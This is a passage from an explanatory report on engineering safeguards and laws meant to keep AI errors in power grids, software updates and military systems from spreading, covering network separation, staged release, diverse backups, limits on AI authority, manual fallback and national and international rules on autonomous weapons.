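An organisation can separate its systems by removing connections or making them one-way. For example, a power station can send readings to head office through a device that physically cannot carry data back, so an infected office computer cannot reach the controls through it. At Davis-Besse, the separated protection systems kept working while the worm disabled the monitoring displays. But the worm-containment simulations suggested that separation has to be nearly complete. A USB stick is thought to have carried the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, into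 a plant with no internet connection.

AI can bypass the separation between networks without a physical connection. Thapa and colleagues list this separation among the security assumptions that AI undermines. In their example, false information reaches the grid through an operator who follows an AI assistant's advice.

Grid operators can also split a grid into "islands", each with enough generation for its own customers. On 4 November 2006, the continental European grid split into three parts by accident. A German company had switched off a line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass, and other lines overloaded. The western part was short of power, and automatic load shedding cut off about 15 million households. But none of the three parts collapsed, and operators reconnected them within 40 minutes.

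A planned split would cut the lines so that each part's supply roughly matches its demand. It can still leave some customers without power. Suppose three regions each use 10 gigawatts and produce 8, 10 and 12. Together they balance, but once they separate, the first region has to cut off a fifth of its demand and the third has 2 gigawatts it cannot use.

The Texas grid is permanently separated from the rest of the country except for a few small links. This protects it from failures in neighbouring grids but limits how much power it can import in an emergency. When a freeze disabled many of the state's power stations in February 2021, operators had to cut off as much as 20 gigawatts of demand, and the links could supply only about one gigawatt. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

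Separation also does nothing about common-mode failure. Two isolated control rooms that install the same faulty model will make the same mistakes.

### Staged release

A supplier can limit the spread of a bad update by sending it to a few machines first and waiting before sending it to the rest. Suppose an update goes to a million machines in three stages and crashes every machine that installs it. Each crashed machine takes a technician half an hour to repair, and 500 technicians are available for ten hours a day.

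| Stage at which the supplier finds the fault | Machines crashed | Repair work | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 hours | 1 day |
| 10% | 100,000 | 50,000 hours | 10 days |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 500,000 hours | 100 days |

The harm probably rises faster than these figures. If 1% of a hospital's computers fail, staff can use others nearby, but they can't if all of them fail. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty July 2024 update to 1% of the affected computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing updates of that kind in stages.

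The early stages of a release can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one machine in 100,000, the first stage has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. That is usually acceptable, because a full release would crash only about ten machines.

A fault is more dangerous when it stays hidden until something triggers it everywhere. In May 2025 Google introduced new code into its cloud service region by region, and nothing went wrong because no region yet had the kind of data that would make the code run. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields. Google did not release this data in stages as it had the code. According to its incident report, the policy was copied around the world within seconds and crashed the service in every region.

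AI models are prone to faults that a staged rollout misses because they appear only under new conditions. A targeting model could work well in 1%, then 10%, then all of an army's units during peacetime, and then fail in every unit on the first day of a war because conditions no longer resemble its training data. Adding more peacetime stages would not have exposed the fault, though tests under simulated wartime conditions might have.

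Waiting is also risky when the update fixes a security flaw. If each of the first two stages lasts a day, 99% of machines remain vulnerable on the first day and 90% on the second, while attackers can study the update to find the flaw.

### Diversity

In principle, several different programs that check each other should catch mistakes that any one of them would make. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to independently write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, then ran every program on a million test cases.

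Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 130 times if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different students made mistakes there without copying each other. Sometimes they made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs.

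Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would give a wrong answer, or none, in about 37 cases per million. That failure rate is 19 times lower than the average for a single program, but more than 30 times higher than it would be if the programs failed independently. In the β model of shared causes, it corresponds to about 5% of failures being shared. Supporters of the method objected that programs written by students without an industrial process were a poor test of it.

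The experiment supports using several AI models as checks, but it is also evidence against multiplying their error rates together. An engineer who assumed that three models failed independently could claim that a system was dozens of times safer than it really was. AI models' errors may well overlap more than those of the students' programs did, since the models learn from much of the same text, and the measured overlaps on exam questions and forecasts are large. Organisations would have to measure the overlap on their own hard cases, such as civilian aircraft near a battle, because it doesn't show up on easy ones.

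Giving each system different information probably helps more than giving each a different model. If one system judges an aircraft by radar and another by its filed flight plan, a radar fault misleads only the first.

Diversity in backup systems is expensive and can introduce new faults. The Space Shuttle carried four computers with identical software and a fifth with software from a different company, in case a shared bug disabled the other four. No crew ever needed the backup in flight, but the first launch, in April 1981, had to wait two days because the fifth computer could not synchronise with the others.

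### Limited authority

The damage an AI system's wrong decision can cause depends on what the system is allowed to do. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for deploying AI with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a way to undo its actions, and human approval for some of them.

The simplest limit is a cap on what the AI system can do. For example, a system that controls a battery might choose any output up to a fixed maximum, which ordinary software or hardware enforces. Sharma and Pursiainen point to international technical guidance that covers such non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. The software or hardware that enforces the cap has to be separate from the AI system, or the fault that produces a bad decision could also remove the cap.

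Limits on individual machines do not ensure that their combined effect is safe. If a faulty price forecast makes a million home batteries start charging at once, each drawing 5 kilowatts, demand jumps by 5 gigawatts. Continental Europe's grid keeps reserves to cover a sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts of supply. Safeguards therefore also have to limit the total or how fast it can change. After its October 2025 outage, Amazon said it would limit how much capacity one of its automatic safeguards could remove from service.

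Reversible actions need less supervision. An agent that tidies a database can move records to a store that keeps them for 30 days, so that a mistake takes an hour's work to undo. Human approval matters most for actions whose harm cannot be undone, such as firing a missile or cutting power to a hospital.

Human approval works only if the person has time to check each recommendation and information that doesn't come from the AI. Suppose a control room receives 60 recommendations an hour and a proper check takes four minutes. One operator can check 15 and will have to approve the other 45 unchecked. If the software may carry out reversible actions by itself and only six recommendations an hour need approval, the operator can check them all properly in 24 minutes. The operator also needs something besides the AI's summary to check them against. The officers who rejected the false missile warnings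 of 1979 and 1980 had satellite and radar data.

Adding warnings is a poor substitute for engineering safeguards. Kahn and colleagues describe Tesla's attempts to keep drivers attentive while its software steers. After investigators had linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and gave them more prominent alerts. Users' videos suggested that the instructions were easy to ignore, and the regulator opened another investigation four months later. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors", which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

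### Manual fallback

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies sent crews to close the substation switches by hand, and power was back within about six hours. The software took much longer to repair. The recovery depended on switches that still worked manually and on staff who knew how to use them.

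Restarting a completely dead grid is hard because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few "black-start" plants, usually hydroelectric or with their own diesel generators. One of these energises a line to a larger station, which starts up and takes on customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay balanced. Operators restore several separate sections of the grid this way and then join them. American rules require each black-start plant to be tested at least every three years, but nobody can rehearse the whole procedure on a real grid without first causing a blackout.

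Backups can also fail for the same reason as the system they are meant to restore. During the Texas freeze of 2021, the grid came within minutes of total collapse. The Wall Street Journal later reported that nine of the state's 13 main black-start generators, which restart the grid after a total blackout, had been out of action at some point because of the cold or a lack of fuel.

Equipment is easier to keep than skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) found that after doctors at four Polish centres began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies, the share of unassisted examinations in which they detected a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed.

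Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. A grid operator would need the same kind of awareness after switching off a faulty AI system, so a drill that covers only the manual controls would miss the main weakness.

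Staff can regularly practice running some systems by hand. A control room that did this one day a month would lose the benefits of its automation about 3% of the time, but any skills the staff had lost would show up while the automation was still available to take over. Other systems are impossible to run manually. People cannot process a large bank's card payments by hand or steer an unstable fighter aircraft without its computers. These systems need a simpler automatic backup or a reduced service, such as a bank handling only wages and food purchases until its main system is back.

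## Laws, military rules and agreements between states

Competition gives armies and firms a reason to leave out engineering safeguards, but laws and agreements could require them. In late 2026, regulators could enforce some duties on power companies and banks, while armies were mostly bound by their own rules and by promises that nobody could verify.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

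The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the US armed forces. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. A commander who launches a weapon knowing roughly what it will attack, where and for how long may already have exercised enough judgement.

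Under the directive, senior officials must review a weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive either review in an urgent case, according to the military news site SOFREP. Some weapons need neither review, including human-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. It is therefore weakest for cyberattacks and close-range fights between drones, where flash war is most plausible.

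Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress has considered a measure, listed in the legislation database AGORA, that would require the defence secretary to report each waiver within 30 days.

The original 2012 directive aimed to reduce failures that lead to unintended attacks. Its list of causes, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy hacking. Any of these can start a cascade, but the directive's requirements cover only the weapon where the fault begins. Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour under realistic conditions, although they cannot include a rival's secret software in the tests. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working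 group but no major new limits.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure it is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, but no one can enforce these instructions in court.

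The memorandum could either reduce or increase monoculture. It directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, which should help, but also to share models across agencies and missions where possible, which would spread any flaw in those models. It also forbids arrangements that let a supplier disable a system the armed forces depend on. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action earlier in 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Removing a supplier's ability to disable a system takes away one outside check, but it also removes a single point from which a mistake or an intruder could disable many units at once.

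Other Pentagon documents point towards more delegation. A targeting manual revised in April describes an expected shift from people starting each action ("in the loop") to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" ("on the loop"), according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The manual adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply describes current practice, so it can be true alongside the manual's forecast. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials had set deadlines for organising a new command for autonomous warfare.

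CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change would make the directive address spreading errors more directly. Reviewers would have to examine the whole process by which a false radar track becomes an order to fire, as well as the missile itself, though still only within one army.

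### The British debate

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Ministers could change this policy without passing a law. Defence officials are now considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor also reports that other NATO countries are debating similar changes.

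Dropping the requirement could let a drone that has lost its radio link finish an attack that would otherwise fail. But at a headquarters with an hour to choose a target, it would save little time and remove a person who might notice an error.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Jensen and colleagues name the seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

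In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2024 statement is narrower, because it would allow software to produce the warning, assess the attack and rank the possible responses, provided that a leader made the final choice.

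None of these statements is a treaty, and no inspectors check whether states follow them. The United States also had an internal ban on removing people from nuclear decisions, in rules that accompanied a 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. A 2026 memorandum cancelled both the earlier memorandum and its rules. It ordered new guidance with a classified annex, so outsiders may not learn whether the ban has returned. Congress separately endorsed human action in nuclear decisions in its defence act for 2025, but only as a statement of policy with no penalty.

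Presidents Trump and Xi appear to have gone further at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general, with Xi calling on both countries to keep AI under human control at all times. Fakti.bg's *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI* notes that Bessent did not make clear whether any written mechanism supports the agreement.

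This promise may not prevent a flash war even if both governments keep it. A skirmish between two drone patrols is not a major operation when it starts. A commander who launches a large operation could also satisfy Bessent's wording and then leave every later shot to software.

### The United Nations talks

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states have not yet agreed on a protocol with specific bans and limits for these weapons. The protocol would be added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The treaty's other protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

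At UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Every decision needs consensus, so one country can block it. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had already caused several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

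The outcome therefore creates no new duty for any army. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a General Assembly committee approved in October.

Some observers and former officers want states to be ready to negotiate outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated this way in 1997 and had a treaty within a year or so, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three countries would not cover the rivalries in which a flash war would do the most damage.

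The talks are mainly about protecting civilians from a weapon that may choose the wrong target. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Two swarms that shoot only at each other would not be affected by a ban on targeting people, but a ban on unpredictable weapons could cover them if the experts decided that a weapon must also behave predictably against an automated opponent. An army would probably struggle to demonstrate that without its opponent's software.

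### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China announced they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' texts, which nearly match except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence. Neither text defines an incident or requires a government to report one.

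In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of a US-China incident channel. Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest some answers. Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson thinks anything that affects nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

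Governments also need to learn of an incident before they can report it. According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, although some state laws do. China's government has wide powers over its companies but divides those powers among several agencies.

According to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Shenzhen meeting produced a promise of more cooperation on AI. It produced no published definition or procedure. Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

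An agreement to set up a working channel between governments would be one of the few aimed at failures that spread from one country's systems to another's. The channel would be too slow to stop the first attacks. If officials need ten minutes to connect, two programs that respond to each other every five seconds will have exchanged 120 attacks by then. The call could still keep the governments from treating those attacks as the start of a war, but only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

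### An agreement on incidents between machines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after their ships and aircraft had harassed each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side, and set up regular meetings where naval officers discussed what had gone wrong. It did not limit how many ships either country could build, which probably made it easier to sign. Dangerous behaviour continued after the agreement, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

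Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. States might agree to set rules for how their drones behave near each other, to mark the autonomous ones, or to keep them out of certain areas. How far apart drones should stay depends on how long people need to react. If two drone boats approach each other at a combined 40 metres a second and their operators need a minute to intervene, the boats should stay at least 2.4 kilometres apart.

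No two rival states have signed an agreement to keep their machines at a distance from each other. Such a rule would directly address the risk that one side's machine sets off the other's, and both sides could check compliance with radar, without seeing any software. It would help least in a deliberate attack, and states that want to contest a stretch of sea may refuse to keep their distance.

### Duties for industry

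The European Union's AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its maker must manage risks, test the system, and design it to log events and let people override or stop it. The organisation that uses it must assign trained people to oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions that they should watch for automation bias. National authorities can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers have delayed them until 2 December 2027.

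Some of the Act's duties extend beyond individual products. High-risk systems must, as far as possible, withstand errors that arise from their interaction with other systems, and makers will have to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. These reports could start to give researchers the record of AI failures they lack, though it would not include near misses. It is also unclear which systems count as high-risk. A program that shuts off a pump is clearly a safety component, but a demand forecast that other software uses to schedule power stations may not be, even though its errors could spread further. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

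Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's introduction mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The duty matters for monoculture because a developer can correct a flaw before it reaches thousands of customers, although the developer may not know what they use the model for.

In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber agencies, with partners in five other countries, published principles for using AI in the computers that control industrial equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, find out what AI their suppliers have built into products, and make sure equipment can fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The advice is sensible, but operators are not legally required to follow it.

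### Rules written for failures that spread

Older rules for banks and power grids deal with failures that spread more directly than the new rules for AI do. Since January 2025, EU law has required each bank and insurer to keep a register of its computing suppliers and assess whether it depends too heavily on a few. Supervisors use the registers to find suppliers that matter to the whole sector, and can then inspect those suppliers directly. The registers provide part of the map of dependencies that is otherwise missing.

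American grid rules were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, but Congress then made them enforceable, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day. Planners must show by simulation that losing any one line, transformer or generator would not start a cascade of failures. None of the AI rules requires an industry to show that it could cope if one widely used model failed everywhere.

| Rule or agreement | Status in late 2026 | What it does about failures that spread |
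|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force, revision overdue | Little, beyond tests for unplanned behaviour |
| Nuclear pledges | Political promises | Keep a person between a false warning and a launch |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Two more years of work | Nothing yet |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed, details open | Could help leaders limit a crisis after it starts |
| Incidents agreement for autonomous forces | Proposal | Would keep rival machines from provoking each other |
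| EU duties for high-risk AI | Delayed to December 2027 | Some, through robustness and reporting |
| Joint guidance on industrial AI | Voluntary | Limits harm at each site |
| EU rules on banks' suppliers | In force | Track dependence on shared suppliers |
| US grid reliability rules | In force | Require tests against cascades |

### Whether anyone can check a promise of human control

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the software setting that Altmann and Sauer describe is much harder to check, because a drone's owner could change it back after the inspectors left. States will not show rivals their targeting code, because rivals could learn from it how to deceive the software.

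Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and did, for inspectors to check later. A computer would turn each record into a short code, called a hash, which the army would hand over at once. Inspectors could later ask for some of the records and recompute their hashes, which would be different if the records had been altered. If an army reported 1,000 attacks and had secretly let software decide 50 of them, inspectors who checked 30 records at random would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one of the 50.

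That works only if the original records are accurate and complete. An army could stage an approval or leave an attack out of its report. The record might also show that an operator pressed a button after two seconds, which satisfies the rule with little judgement. Inspectors could look for such short times, but armies at war seem unlikely to give them the data.

A promise between states can be useful without inspections if breaking it would bring little advantage. This is true of nuclear launch, because most leaders can spare several minutes to check an alarm. But a promise of human control may not guarantee much, since even the Soviet Perimeter system would have met it.

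Treaties without inspections also have a mixed record. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) cites the 1972 ban on biological weapons as an example of cooperation driven by fear of catastrophe. The ban has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it. Rules about visible behaviour, such as keeping drones apart, are therefore a better basis for trust between rivals than rules about who or what decides to fire.

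### Whether restraint leaves a state behind

Kritski and Almeida observe that Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage. The British official expressed the same fear in the remark about adversaries. The argument against restraint is strong where jamming is common, because a drone that must wait for its operator is useless there. A government that alone gave up drones that can act without an operator would lose equipment, territory and perhaps soldiers.

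Supporters of limits reply that a machine's mistakes can also harm its own side, as they did when Patriot crews hit friendly forces, and that the laws of war apply whether or not the enemy obeys them. Bessent, who wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, said that requiring human involvement in major operations had nothing to do with competition. His claim is plausible for decisions that already take hours, but less so for a ship under missile attack, which is why even the American directive exempts that kind of defence from senior review.

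Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons in Geneva, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). So a state that is fighting for survival with increasingly autonomous drones can still see some value in common rules. Ukraine may also expect the final text to permit the drones it needs.

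Limits on weapons may not last when states feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all announced that they would leave the treaty against anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. They had kept the ban for years while they seemed to be giving up little by doing so. A limit on autonomous drones at the front would face the same pressure, but a frightened government would find it much easier to keep a limit on automated nuclear launch.
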